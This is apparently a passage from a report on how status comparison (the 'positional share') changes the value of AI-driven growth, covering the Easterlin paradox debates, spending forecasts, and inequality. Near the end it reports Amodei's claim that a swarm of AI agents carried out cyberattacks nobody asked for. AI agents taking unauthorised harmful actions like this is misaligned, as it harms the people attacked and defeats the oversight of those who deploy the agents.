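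The third point comes from the tunnel effect, which Hirschman and Rothschild named in 1973. A driver stuck in a tunnel is glad when the next lane starts moving, because it suggests that her own lane will move soon. While she is hopeful, a happiness survey would find little or no harm from other people's progress. If her lane stays still, she'll presumably become less pleased that the other lane is moving.

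Studies of poor countries have produced particularly mixed results, according to Akay and colleagues. Two studies of South Africa found that richer neighbours were good for people's well-being, at least among the poor. In Malawi, neighbours' income made no difference to most people but lowered the well-being of the relatively well-off. Researchers tried several comparison groups for farmers in rural Ethiopia and found no significant effect with any. In Nepal, however, relative consumption mattered even for people who consumed very little.

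Barrington-Leigh and Helliwell note in *Empathy and Emulation* that several studies had found large losses from neighbours' incomes, even though there are many reasons to expect prosperous neighbours to be an advantage. A regression measures the net effect, which can be zero even when the benefits and losses are both large.

### Choosing the comparison group

Most of these studies assume that people compare themselves with whichever group the researcher can measure. When the European Social Survey asked people in 18 countries whose income they were most likely to compare with their own, 36% named colleagues, 15% friends, 6% family members and 7% others. The remaining 36% said they didn't compare their income with anyone's. In a survey in rural China, 40% of people compared themselves with others in their village and 29% with their neighbours.

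If the Europeans who said they don't compare really have a share of zero, and nobody has a share above 1, the average share can't be higher than 0.64. That would rule out an average close to 1. But people may not notice that they compare, or may not like to admit it.

An estimate based on only one comparison group can also have the wrong sign. One of the studies found that people in South Africa were better off when their neighbours were richer but worse off when others of their own race were richer. Among people who had moved from rural China to cities, well-being rose with the income of urban workers and fell with the income of other migrants and of workers in their home region. A study that measured only urban workers' income would find a negative positional share for the migrants.

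AI growth of the kind Jones models raises the income of all these groups at once, so the relevant loss is the total across them. If d is 0.1 for colleagues, 0.1 for neighbours and 0.05 for relatives, and b is 0.5, the overall share is 0.5, although no single group accounts for more than 0.2. Studies of neighbours alone may pick up some of the losses from other groups, because people in rich areas often have rich colleagues and relatives too, but we have no reason to expect these studies to capture all of those losses.

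People may also change whom they compare themselves with. Psychologists have found that some people look at those worse off to feel better, and at those doing better to motivate themselves. Someone upset by a neighbour's new wealth could start paying more attention to somebody else. The Dutch results were collected after six months, so they are weak evidence about whether that happens over the decades for which AI growth might continue.

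### The range these studies support

For rich countries, the evidence supports a positional share from about 0.2 to 1. The lower end comes from Norway's tax records and the upper end from the American and German regressions. The lower figure assumes that Norwegians barely compared incomes before the website.

The lower half of this range seems more plausible. Luttmer's result may partly reflect higher rents, and a share of 1 is hard to reconcile with the many people who say they don't compare themselves with others, or who in the survey experiments refused to give up any income for a better position. If half of the comparison in Norway already took place before 2001, which is a guess, the share is 0.35 to 0.45. That is close to the Costa Rican average of 0.45 and includes Jones's threshold of 0.4.

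The two methods also agree for poor countries, where most of the happiness studies find little or no harm from other people's income and the survey choices gave low shares, from 0.05 to 0.14. Kenya and Nepal are exceptions. Even a share of zero might reflect some envy offset by the practical advantages of having a richer neighbour.

All of these estimates come from comparing people within the same country. If an American compares herself with the typical American as well as with her neighbours, a rise in the national average lowers her satisfaction wherever she lives. A study that compares one area with another in the same year can't detect that loss, because it affects both areas equally.

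## National growth and happiness over decades

Trends in national happiness capture people's comparisons with the country as a whole. Whichever fellow citizens people compare themselves with, average happiness should rise only from gains that aren't cancelled out by other people's losses in status. These trends are therefore the closest thing economists have to a direct test of what growth is worth when everyone shares in it.

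The test compares two gains. The private gain is how much a person's happiness rises when only her income doubles. The social gain is how much average happiness rises when everyone's income doubles. If comparison is the only thing that separates them, then in the ratio form

α = 1 − social gain / private gain

The positional share is 0 if a doubling raises happiness by 0.3 points in both cases, and 1 if the national average doesn't change.

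### The Easterlin paradox today

Easterlin's original evidence on trends came from the United States alone, but economists now compare many countries. O'Connor (2026) writes in *The Easterlin Paradox* that richer people and countries are happier than poorer ones at any one time, but that countries that grow faster over the long run don't gain happiness any faster. This can hold even when happiness is rising, as it has in most countries.

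Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in an earlier paper also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, tested this with two sets of surveys. In the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which cover 67 countries for an average of 27 years, people rate their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 10. In the Gallup World Poll, which covers 123 countries from 2005 to 2019, people place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). For each country, Easterlin and O'Connor fitted a straight line through the happiness scores and calculated the average growth rate, then checked whether the lines were steeper in countries that grew faster.

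Once they left out ex-communist countries whose data covered only an economic recovery, they found no significant relation between growth and happiness in either survey. An extra percentage point of growth was associated with about 0.001 extra points of happiness a year in the first survey and 0.002 in the second. At those rates, a country would have to grow one percentage point faster for 1,000 years (first survey) or 500 years (second survey) to gain one point of happiness. Even at their largest estimate, 0.01 points a year, it would take 100 years.

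In some countries, happiness stayed flat or fell during rapid growth. Nigeria's economy more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, according to O'Connor, while average life satisfaction fell. Happiness in Japan was flat from 1958 to 1987, during one of the fastest economic expansions on record. In China, happiness fell in the 1990s as unemployment rose and the social safety net broke down, then recovered.

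In Jones's second model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. If each of the eight extra percentage points added 0.01 points a year to average happiness, it would rise by one point in about 12 years. This extrapolation is weak. The 0.01 estimate comes from Gallup's ex-communist countries, which Easterlin and O'Connor consider unsuitable for measuring long-run trends. With their preferred estimates, the same gain would take 62 or 125 years. No country has sustained eight extra percentage points of growth for long enough to show what happens, and O'Connor has noted that the effect might diminish at high growth rates, since China and India gained little happiness from theirs. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because people in high-income countries already average 6.7 on Gallup's ladder, and after 41 years everyone would be at the top, which represents the best possible life.

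The 100-year figure also makes the effect sound smaller than it is. An extra percentage point of annual growth for a century makes a country only 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. If that much extra income raises happiness by one point, each doubling of income raises it by about 0.7 points, which is more than the gap between countries today would suggest.

### Why some economists reject the paradox

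Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that growth does make countries happier, and later updated their work with Daniel Sacks. Part of the case against the paradox comes from comparing the happiness gap between richer and poorer people within a country with the gap between richer and poorer countries. If people cared mostly about how they compare with their fellow citizens, someone with twice her neighbour's income would be much happier than her neighbour, but a country twice as rich as another would be only slightly happier.

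The data show the reverse. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) used Gallup interviews with 1.5 million people from 2009 to 2019. Within a country, a person with twice another's income was 0.31 points higher on the ladder. A country with twice another's income was 0.52 points higher. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers had found about 0.59 in earlier Gallup data. (These figures are converted from the published estimates to doublings of income.) If differences between countries measured the social gain, the positional share would be negative.

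But rich countries differ from poor ones in more than income. Easterlin and O'Connor argue that the countries that industrialised first were also early to adopt policies that make people happier. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its income per person was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars, and Costa Rica began its social policies in the 1940s, when its income per person was about $3,000. Today's happiness gap between rich and poor countries might therefore reflect pensions and health care rather than income itself.

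Oparina and colleagues tested part of this by accounting for social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. The link between national income and happiness shrank by almost half, and in rich countries they could no longer distinguish it from zero. This result doesn't settle the argument, because growth may have paid for some of the health care and support. If it did, those benefits belong in the social gain.

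Following countries over time avoids some of these problems. Oparina and colleagues found that when a country's income doubled relative to its own past, average happiness rose by 0.43 points, after they accounted for changes affecting all countries in a given year. The relation was statistically significant in low- and middle-income countries but not in high-income countries, where the estimate was very imprecise. With all the social factors included, the high-income estimate was 0.19 points per doubling, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. That range includes both a social gain of zero and one larger than the private gain. Oparina and colleagues say their rich-country results are consistent with a substantial effect in either direction. This is a serious gap for the AI question because Jones's calculations start from American living standards.

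### Booms, recoveries and long-run trends

Easterlin and O'Connor's main reply is that their critics measure short-run movements rather than long-run trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so over a few years it moves with the economy even if the long-run trends are unrelated. They point out that Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers left out an available wave of the World Values Survey and split European data spanning up to 30 years into ten-year periods. O'Connor sees a similar weakness in analyses like that of Oparina and colleagues, which rely on year-to-year changes. Oparina and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the business cycle by accounting for unemployment, but acknowledge that their 11-year period is short.

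Recessions hurt even though everyone gets poorer together, which may seem at odds with the comparison explanation of the paradox. Easterlin and O'Connor suggest that people whose income falls compare it with their own previous peak, because they took on rents and mortgages when they could afford them. If slower AI development means a country grows at 2% instead of 10%, it forgoes income it has never had, so nobody falls behind on a mortgage as a result. Evidence from recessions would apply only if slowing AI caused a downturn, for example by ending an investment boom.

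The other main dispute is whether to include the ex-communist countries. When communism collapsed, incomes fell sharply and happiness probably did too. In 13 of these countries, the World Values Survey data begin near the end of the collapse or later, so they capture only the recovery. Including these countries produces a significant positive relation between growth and happiness. Easterlin and O'Connor exclude them because a recovery isn't a long-run trend. They also found that life satisfaction rose by about 0.135 points a year across the group, regardless of how fast each country's economy grew.

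This is a good reason to leave them out, but the result still depends heavily on which countries remain, as Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* shows by reworking the estimates. The preferred Gallup result is equivalent to 0.17 points per doubling of income. It rises to 0.3 if India is excluded along with China, on the argument that India also moved gradually away from socialism. Using data from 2020 instead of 2019 also raises it to 0.3, although the first year of the pandemic is a strange end point for a long-run trend. Adding eight countries with only 10 or 11 years of data raises it to 0.4.

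O'Connor replied that these numbers fall within the range he and Easterlin had already published, and that they come from the survey with the shorter history. Both points are correct, but that range includes both a social gain close to zero and a social gain as large as the private gain.

### Michael Plant and the case against putting growth first

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, was responding to Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies cost-effective ways to improve well-being. Plant had used the paradox against the view that societies can progress mainly by growing faster. If faster growth doesn't make people happier, he argued, governments should look directly for things that do, such as job security, mental health care and cleaner air. He also noted that faster growth might bring unsafe AI sooner, a danger that data on average happiness don't capture.

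Founders Pledge answered that the effect of growth only looks negligible because one extra percentage point is a small change. If growth rises from 2% to 3%, income takes 71 years to reach double what it would have been on the slower path. Easterlin and O'Connor's two preferred estimates therefore imply gains of 0.07 and 0.17 points per doubling. The Happier Lives Institute's review of cash transfers to poor people found that doubling a recipient's income raised their well-being by about 0.2 points. On the higher estimate, doubling national income might raise each person's well-being nearly as much as doubling that person's income alone.

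O'Connor objected to comparing 71 years of growth with a single doubling, because income is higher throughout those years. He calculated that the extra income adds up to about 32 years of doubled income. Founders Pledge responded that people are also happier throughout those years, so the extra happiness must be added up too. After 13.5 years of one extra percentage point of annual growth, the gains add up to one year of doubled income and one year of happiness 0.2 points higher. O'Connor accepted this calculation but still thought the gains too slow to make growth a priority.

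Founders Pledge's way of counting is more useful for estimating the positional share. Whether the gains cancel out depends on how much happiness a given rise in income brings when everyone gets it, compared with when one person does. A long wait for a small rise in happiness may be a reason for a government to try something else first, but it doesn't show that the gains cancel out.

Plant responded that there probably isn't enough data to know whether the paradox is true. He credited the economist Caspar Kaiser with pointing out that the World Values Survey estimate of 0.001 has a standard error three times as large. By this report's calculation, that gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.5 points per doubling. Plant compared the problem to looking for climate change in only 100 years of data.

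He didn't accept that we should assume a positive effect until shown otherwise. Founders Pledge had proposed starting from the evidence on cash transfers, which the national estimates gave little reason to revise. But a transfer makes a few people richer than those around them, and part of their gain may come from that. Expecting a whole society to gain as much assumes that none of the gain is positional, which is the point in dispute.

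Founders Pledge also tested health, pollution and social safety nets in place of growth, and found that their relationships with happiness were weaker or ran in the wrong direction. It had little confidence in these results. O'Connor pointed out that the safety-net figures measured spending, which rises automatically when more people are out of work. He and Easterlin had found that in ten European countries, the generosity of the safety net was the best predictor of long-run changes in life satisfaction.

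### Whether people grade their lives more strictly

People might also be getting happier without reporting it. Suppose a woman rates her life 7 in 1990. By 2020 she is happier, but her idea of a 10 has also risen, so she still answers 7. She would give the same answers under habituation, in which she feels no better. Gallup's question may encourage such a shift because it asks about the best possible life, and growth can improve what is possible.

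O'Connor replies that average happiness does rise and fall over long periods. Easterlin's first American data showed a sustained rise followed by a fall, and most countries have had upward trends since. So people can't be raising their standards fast enough to keep scores constant, though they could still be raising them enough to hide part of the gain.

Comparing countries removes some of this problem. If people everywhere become stricter at the same pace, every country's trend is too low by the same amount, and the difference between fast-growing and slow-growing countries stays the same. Stricter grading can hide the benefits of growth only if standards rise faster where incomes rise faster. That seems plausible, and the shift wouldn't need to be large. If the true social gain were 0.31 points per doubling and surveys showed only 0.07, people would have to mark their lives down by 0.24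 points each time national income doubled. At 2% growth, that is about 0.007 points a year. (These are original calculations.)

Tests of how people use the scales help only a little. In a YouGov poll, Americans largely agreed on how to score words such as "terrible" and "perfect" from 0 to 10, which suggests that people living at the same time use the numbers similarly. But people decades ago could have meant something different by an 8. A 2024 study by Nilsson and colleagues, which O'Connor cites, found that the ladder question makes people think about power and wealth. The Gallup data may therefore exaggerate how much growth improves people's lives overall, an error in the opposite direction. A better test would ask people in different decades to rate the same described life.

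If rising standards hide real gains, the positional share is lower than national trends suggest. This possibility is a reason not to treat a flat happiness trend as proof that growth is worthless.

### From national trends to a positional share

The table shows the share that each estimate implies, calculated for this report. One column uses the private gain of 0.31 points per doubling that Oparina and colleagues found by comparing people within countries. The other uses the 0.2 points from cash transfers.

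| Estimate of the social gain | Points per doubling | Share if private gain is 0.31 | Share if private gain is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, without recovering ex-communist countries | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Gallup, without ex-communist countries | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Gallup, also without India | 0.3 | 0.03 | below 0 |
| Either survey, with ex-communist countries | 0.4 | below 0 | below 0 |
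| Oparina and colleagues, all countries over time | 0.43 | below 0 | below 0 |

The threshold in Jones's main example is 0.4, so moving one country between groups can reverse the decision to start the AI. Sampling error alone makes the share in every row uncertain, and in the first row the share could be as low as 0 or as high as 1.

The choice of private gain matters too. As in the studies of neighbours, the figure of 0.31 probably includes some of the benefit of good health. Here, though, that makes the share look too high instead of too low, because the social gain comes from separate data. Oparina and colleagues found that when surveys in Britain, Australia and Germany followed the same people over time, the effect of income was only a quarter to a half as large as in a simple comparison between people. If the same were true worldwide, even the first row would imply a share of between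 about 0.1 and 0.55. (Errors in reported income probably account for some of the drop, so the true correction may be smaller.)

National trends also do not account for comparisons with people abroad. A country that grows faster than others gains international standing, which may explain some of its extra happiness. If AI made all countries richer together, this gain would cancel out as well.

The national data are too uncertain to replace the range of 0.2 to 1 from studies within rich countries, or to override the reasons for preferring its lower half. But they make it harder to be confident in a share near 1, because the best-known evidence for such a share depends on which countries and years are included.

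### Other reasons growth may not raise happiness

Easterlin and O'Connor consider comparison the main cause of the paradox, and O'Connor notes that it could in theory explain both halves by itself. But even a perfectly measured flat trend in happiness could have other causes, and the value of faster growth depends on which causes produced it.

Habituation can explain why happiness stays flat as a country gets richer. It explains less well why rich people are happier than poor people in the same country, because most people in both groups have had time to get used to their incomes. Habituation doesn't change the positional share. But if people don't foresee it, they will give up too much safety for money, and Jones's value of 6 for a year of life will be too low. A higher value would make faster growth less attractive relative to the risk.

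Inequality is another possible cause. Mikucka and colleagues, whose work O'Connor reviews, found that growth was more likely to go with rising happiness when income inequality was stable or falling. If most of the extra income goes to the rich, average income rises but the typical person gains less, and each extra dollar benefits its recipient less. If the gains from AI went mostly to the rich, faster growth would be worth less than Jones's simple model implies, even if nobody cared about status.

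Growth may also damage things that people value. *Economic growth and social crisis* (Akao and Bartolini, 2026) develops this explanation for the United States, where happiness has declined since the 1970s despite economic growth. In the model, growth weakens trust and social ties, and people spend money to protect themselves from the consequences. For example, someone who no longer trusts her neighbours might buy a burglar alarm. The purchase adds to GDP but only replaces some of the security she used to have for free. People then work more to pay for such things, which produces more growth and further weakens their social ties.

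In this model, social decline and comparison reinforce each other. Akao and Bartolini cite research by Bartolini and colleagues that found a strong link between relative income and well-being among socially isolated people, but none among people with rich social lives. If that link is causal, the positional share isn't fixed and could rise as people become more isolated.

For Jones's decision, it matters whether growth causes the social decline or merely happens at the same time. If growth causes it, the damage reduces the social gain, as comparison does. If comparison cancels 40% of the private gain and damage to social ties cancels another 20%, 40% is left. With growth of 10% and a value of life of 6, the highest annual risk worth taking would be 1.67% if nothing cancelled the private gain, 1% if only comparison did, and 0.67% if both did. These original calculations treat the value of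 life as entirely private. If the decline has some other cause, such as people watching more television, it would hide the benefits of growth without reducing them, and slowing AI would not restore the lost happiness.

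## Which gains from AI would be positional

All of these estimates come from people buying today's goods at today's prices. A much richer economy would sell different things, and people compare themselves with others more on some purchases than on others. Someone may enjoy a bigger house mainly because it is bigger than her neighbours' houses, but the relief she gets from back pain treatment doesn't depend on whether they are in pain. The positional share of AI growth therefore depends partly on what the growth lets people buy.

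### From single goods to a whole budget

The proof by Alpizar and colleagues that the share for income is a weighted average of the shares for individual goods offers a way to forecast it. Someone who spends her money sensibly gets the same satisfaction from the last dollar she spends on each good, because otherwise she would move money from one to another. If she spends 60 cents of an extra dollar on housing and 40 cents on holidays, then 60% of the added satisfaction comes from housing and 40% from holidays. Some fraction of each part comes from comparison, so

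share for income = sum over all goods of (fraction of the next dollar spent on the good × the good's own positional share)

The paper's main text describes the weights as the fractions of income that people already spend on each good, but the proof uses the fractions they would spend out of their next dollar of income, and the two can differ a lot. If a family spends 40% of its income on housing, and that spending rises by 5% when its income rises by 10%, only 20 cents of its next dollar goes to housing.

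Suppose one person spends 60 cents of her next dollar on housing, 20 on cars, 10 on insurance and 10 on leisure, while another spends 10 cents on housing, 10 on cars, 20 on insurance and 60 on leisure. The table shows original calculations of their positional shares, using the Costa Rican averages in the ratio form and treating vacation as leisure.

| Assumption about the goods | Mostly housing and cars | Mostly leisure and insurance |
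|---|---|---|
| Averages for all students | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Without students who gave the same extreme answer for every good | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Averages for all students, but leisure not positional | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Averages for all students, but neither leisure nor insurance positional | 0.45 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the two budgets give similar results because the students cared almost as much about how their vacation and insurance compared with other people's as about how their cars did. If the questionnaire caused this, as the researchers suspected, the lower rows are more realistic, and what people buy affects the results much more. In the third row, the highest annual risk worth taking in Jones's main example would be about 0.9% for the first person and 1.3% for the second.

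The proof also assumes fixed prices, but AI would make some things much cheaper and could make others more expensive. If everyone spends part of a raise on land in fixed supply, like Hirsch's seafront, they only bid up its price, and all of their real gain is in other goods.

When a whole society gets richer together, goods should be weighted by how much more of each the economy produces, which may differ from what each person would buy if she alone got richer. A growth rate already adjusted for land prices excludes land, so only the positional shares of the other goods matter.

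### Whether richer people compare more

The share could also change if people compare the same goods more, or less, as they get richer. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner think it rises with income, based on the 2008 review by Clark and colleagues and a study by Corazzini, Esposito and Majorano. They also mention opposing work by Moav and Neeman, who showed in 2012 how poor people could be especially concerned with status and presented some supporting evidence. In Moav and Neeman's theory, spending on status can help keep people poor.

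The survey experiments are just as divided. Shares were low in Ethiopia and Uganda, but within Costa Rica, richer students had slightly lower shares than poorer ones. The Costa Rican result may not be an effect of income. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that parents who put less effort into seeking status might earn more and pass their attitudes on to their children, but they add that the reverse is also possible, since wanting status can motivate people to get rich.

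None of this evidence follows the same people as they become several times richer. The comparison between countries gives some reason to expect the share to rise as a very poor country reaches middle income. It gives little guidance about Americans who become ten times as rich, because no population has lived at that level.

Even a slow change would matter over a long run of AI growth. In Jones's simpler model with logarithmic utility, a constant share of 0.2 means running the AI for 25 years, at a total extinction risk of 22%. If the share instead starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 each time consumption doubles, society should stop after 19 years, at a risk of 17%. If it falls by 0.02 with each doubling, the AI should run for 36 years, at a risk of 30%. (These are original calculations in the ratio form.)

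### What might stay scarce

Economists writing about advanced AI have recently begun to ask what people will still compete for when machines can make almost everything cheaply. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, live performers and tailors.

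Imas supports this forecast with findings about how people spend money. In a 2022 survey of American households, the richest fifth spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75% of past shifts in spending and work between sectors, such as from farming to services. Changes in relative prices explain the rest.

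Imas has also tested how much people value having something that others can't have. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human and 21% to the value of one made with AI.

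By this report's calculation, exclusivity accounts for about half of the value of the product in the first experiment, 31% of the value of the human-made print and 17% of the value of the AI-made one. These percentages are shares of the total value of single objects that other people want, not of the benefit of an extra dollar, so they can't be used as positional shares for income. But AI would mostly add machine-made goods, and the percentages suggest that these may be less positional than handmade ones.

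It is unclear how much of this is about status. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that a human-made print loses value when there are 500 copies because it no longer seems to connect the buyer with the artist. Someone can enjoy that connection without caring whether her neighbour has a similar one with another artist. If the connection is the main reason, the 31% overstates how much of the value comes from comparison with other people.

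*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as machines meet more of people's needs, a "status games economy" will emerge in which proof that a human did the work becomes a luxury. People would pay for handmade goods and live theatre because their supply is limited. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects land, energy, other physical resources and human time to remain limited, and Imas adds computing power.

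Philip Trammell, who also took part in the interview, disagrees with Imas about what people will spend their money on. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting how people would live after automation. She might have expected people to soon have all the yurts, yoghurt and horses they wanted and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and the fraction spent on singers stayed tiny. Trammell's main prediction is that new machine-made goods will keep it tiny. In a comment on Imas's essay, he argues that today's rich are a poor guide to future spending, just as a medieval English lord's spending wouldn't have shown how an equally rich American spends money now.

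Imas replies that economists lack the data to settle this, because nobody has measured, for most kinds of work, how much customers would pay to keep a human involved. Even the scarcity of land is disputed. Patel suspects that houses will matter less in an AI economy, because much of their value comes from being near other people.

A good can stay scarce without being positional. A patient benefits from an attentive nurse even if every other patient has one. The supply of human attention can also grow, because people whose jobs machines take over could spend those hours caring for or teaching one another. The gains cancel out only if people want more attention than others get, or if everyone bids for the same few people, such as the most famous tutor.

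The share of people who can hold high rank is fixed, since only one person in ten can be in the top tenth, and this was equally true when everyone was poorer. People would get a larger share of their satisfaction from rank in an AI economy only if they came to care less about other things.

The budget rule shows how much the disagreement between Imas and Trammell matters. Suppose machine-made goods have a positional share of 0.4. Imas's forecast might suggest that half of the next dollar goes on human services. The positional share for income would then be 0.2 if those services aren't positional and 0.48 if people compare them as much as they compare housing. Trammell's forecast might suggest that only a tenth goes on human services. The share would then be between 0.36 and 0.42, so it would depend almost entirely on the machine-made goods. Most of those goods don't exist yet, so nobody can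 survey people about them. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 seems a sensible forecast, but it is hardly narrower than the range of plausible shares today.

New technology can also raise what people expect of one another. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Betsey Stevenson writes that when American homes got washing machines and vacuum cleaners, families came to expect cleaner houses, whiter clothes and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together do now. If people enjoyed a clean house only when it was cleaner than their neighbours', they gained little from the machines at first. But cleaner clothes are also more pleasant to wear, and the hours eventually fell. Stevenson expects AI to raise standards for office work in the same way before it frees much time.

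### When the owners of AI pull ahead

The discount of 1 − α assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies receive most of the gains, people who receive none of them fall further behind and lose status.

Suppose half of a country's people earn $80,000 and the other half earn $20,000, so the average is $50,000. Everyone compares their income with that average, and the positional share is 0.4. AI then raises the average by 10%, or $5,000. This rise hurts each person as much as a 4% pay cut would. If all incomes grow by 10%, everyone is 6% better off overall. If the richer half owns the AI and gets all the extra income, each of its members receives $10,000, a raise of 12.5%. They are then 8.5% better off overall, and the poorer half are 4% worse off.

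| Who gets the growth | Richer half | Poorer half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Only the richer half | 8.5% | −4% | 2.25% |
| Only the richer half, if nobody compared incomes | 12.5% | 0% | 6.25% |

(These original calculations use the ratio form and logarithmic utility, and treat growth as a continuous rate, as Jones does.)

Even without comparison, growth that goes only to the richer half is worth 6.25% on average instead of 10%, because people who already have more benefit less from each extra dollar. Comparison removes another 4 percentage points, which is 64% of the remaining value, compared with 40% when growth is equal. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption on average, the highest annual risk worth taking is 1% when everyone shares the growth and less than 0.4% when only the richer half does.

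The result depends on whom people compare themselves with. If rich and poor people compare themselves only with others in their own group, comparison would still remove the usual 40% of the gain, because incomes rise together within each group. The poorer half then loses nothing and the richer half gains 7.5%, so the average gain is 3.75% and the highest acceptable annual risk is about 0.6%.

If the owners of AI bought up land and pushed up rents, even people who don't compare themselves with others would be worse off, though that loss should be counted in the measure of growth.

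Stevenson warns that early gains from AI could go to a few firms. Between 1760 and 1840, British output per head rose while wages barely did, and many workers died before the Industrial Revolution improved workers' lives. She concludes that AI could raise average well-being a lot if the income is broadly shared, but only a little if it stays concentrated. Her argument relies only on the shrinking benefit of each extra dollar. She reads the happiness data as showing that comparing incomes with other people has little effect on happiness. If comparison does matter, concentrated growth is worse than she suggests.

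Nobody knows how concentrated the gains will be. In the interview with Patel, Imas contrasted electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and businesses using it, with social media, whose profits went mostly to the platforms. Trammell pointed out that even if a few leading companies earned most of the money, their ownership could be widely shared, because governments could buy shares and give them to everyone. Such a policy would raise the social value of AI growth and therefore the amount of risk worth taking for it.

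### People in poor countries

The low positional shares in Ethiopia and Uganda fit the budget rule. Poor households spend much of each extra dollar on food, medicine or a better roof, which help even when the neighbours get them too.

These people could have the most to lose from slower growth. For someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American, Jones's formula with logarithmic utility values a year of life at 3.7 years of consumption instead of 6. With a positional share of 0.1 and growth of 10%, the highest annual risk worth taking for her is 2.4%. For an American with a share of 0.4, it is 1%. But if AI raises her income by only 2% a year, her limit falls to 0.5%, and she should be more cautious than the American. (These are original calculations that treat the value of life as private.)

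So for her, whether AI growth reaches her country matters more than the positional share does. Imas worries that it might not, because many poor countries have grown by making goods for rich ones, and robots could let rich countries make those goods at home. He thinks poor countries could also adopt AI quickly and skip stages of development, as happened when mobile banking became more common in Nigeria than in Germany. Trammell suggests that poor countries' governments buy shares in the companies that will profit from AI, so that even modest savings could pay for much more later.

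A single limit on risk for the whole world would have to combine these cases. Using an American positional share for everyone would undervalue growth that reaches poor people, and using Jones's growth rate instead would overvalue growth that doesn't reach them.

### Whether satisfaction from outranking others should count

So far the calculations have counted status like any other source of well-being, so being ahead of others adds to a person's welfare and being behind subtracts from it. Some people think a government should ignore feelings about status, especially the pleasure of having more than others.

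The argument for counting status gains is that they affect how good people's lives are, and economists normally accept people's own views about what makes them better off. The shame someone feels about her clothes in public is real. The argument against counting them is that a society shouldn't treat one person's enjoyment of another's lower position as a benefit. Imas recalls Rousseau's view that the need to feel superior caused most of the miseries of social life, and a government that agreed might not want to encourage that need.

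In *Paternalism against Veblen* (2018), Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman compare income taxes under a government that respects people's concern for relative consumption and one that doesn't. The rules for setting marginal tax rates are often very similar. Both governments tax income more than they would if nobody cared about status, the first to make people take account of the harm their consumption does to others, and the second to discourage them from working so hard for a satisfaction it considers worthless.

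The same thing happens with equal AI growth. In the ratio form with logarithmic utility, a person's well-being has two parts:

well-being = (1 − α) × ln(own consumption) + α × ln(own consumption / others' consumption)

A government that ignores status drops the second part. When everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, the second part doesn't change, so the discount for AI growth doesn't depend on settling this dispute. With a share of 0.4, 10% growth is worth 6% either way.

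When growth is unequal, the two views diverge. The table shows average gains for the same two groups as before.

| Who gets the growth | Status counts | Status doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 6% | 6% |
| Only the richer half | 2.25% | 3.75% |
| Only the poorer half | 21% | 15% |

A government that takes status into account is less willing to risk extinction for growth that only the rich receive than one that ignores it, because it also counts the distress of those left behind. It also places more value on growth that helps the poor catch up, even though the rich lose some of their lead.

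A middle position counts the pain of falling behind but not the pleasure of being ahead. It seems easier to defend than ignoring both, because wanting to avoid humiliation doesn't require wishing anyone else ill. With equal growth it again gives 6%. If only the richer half gains, the average falls to 1.75%, lower than under either of the other views, because the poorer half's loss of status counts in full and no gain in status offsets it.

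Some benefits of a high position also have little to do with feelings. A family that earns more than its neighbours may get its children into a better school because it can afford a house near it. A government that refuses to count the pleasure of outranking others would still have reason to count the schooling. These advantages cancel out when all families get richer and compete for the same places, but unequal growth can take them away from families whose incomes haven't fallen.

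## What the measured shares do to the price of delay

During 2026, the debate about AI shifted from whether to build it to how fast. In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call on AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had started to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spend it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

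The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Amodei did not sign a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. He says the models of that time were too weak for researchers to have learned much from the extra months.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), suggesting a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. He still opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Others want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland wrote for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very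 small will take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China.

Each of these proposals gives up some growth for some safety, and a positional share makes giving up that growth a smaller loss. Jones's second model doesn't include this choice, because its planner adopts AI now or never. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, and a small extension of his model is enough to calculate how much lower.

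### The price of one year

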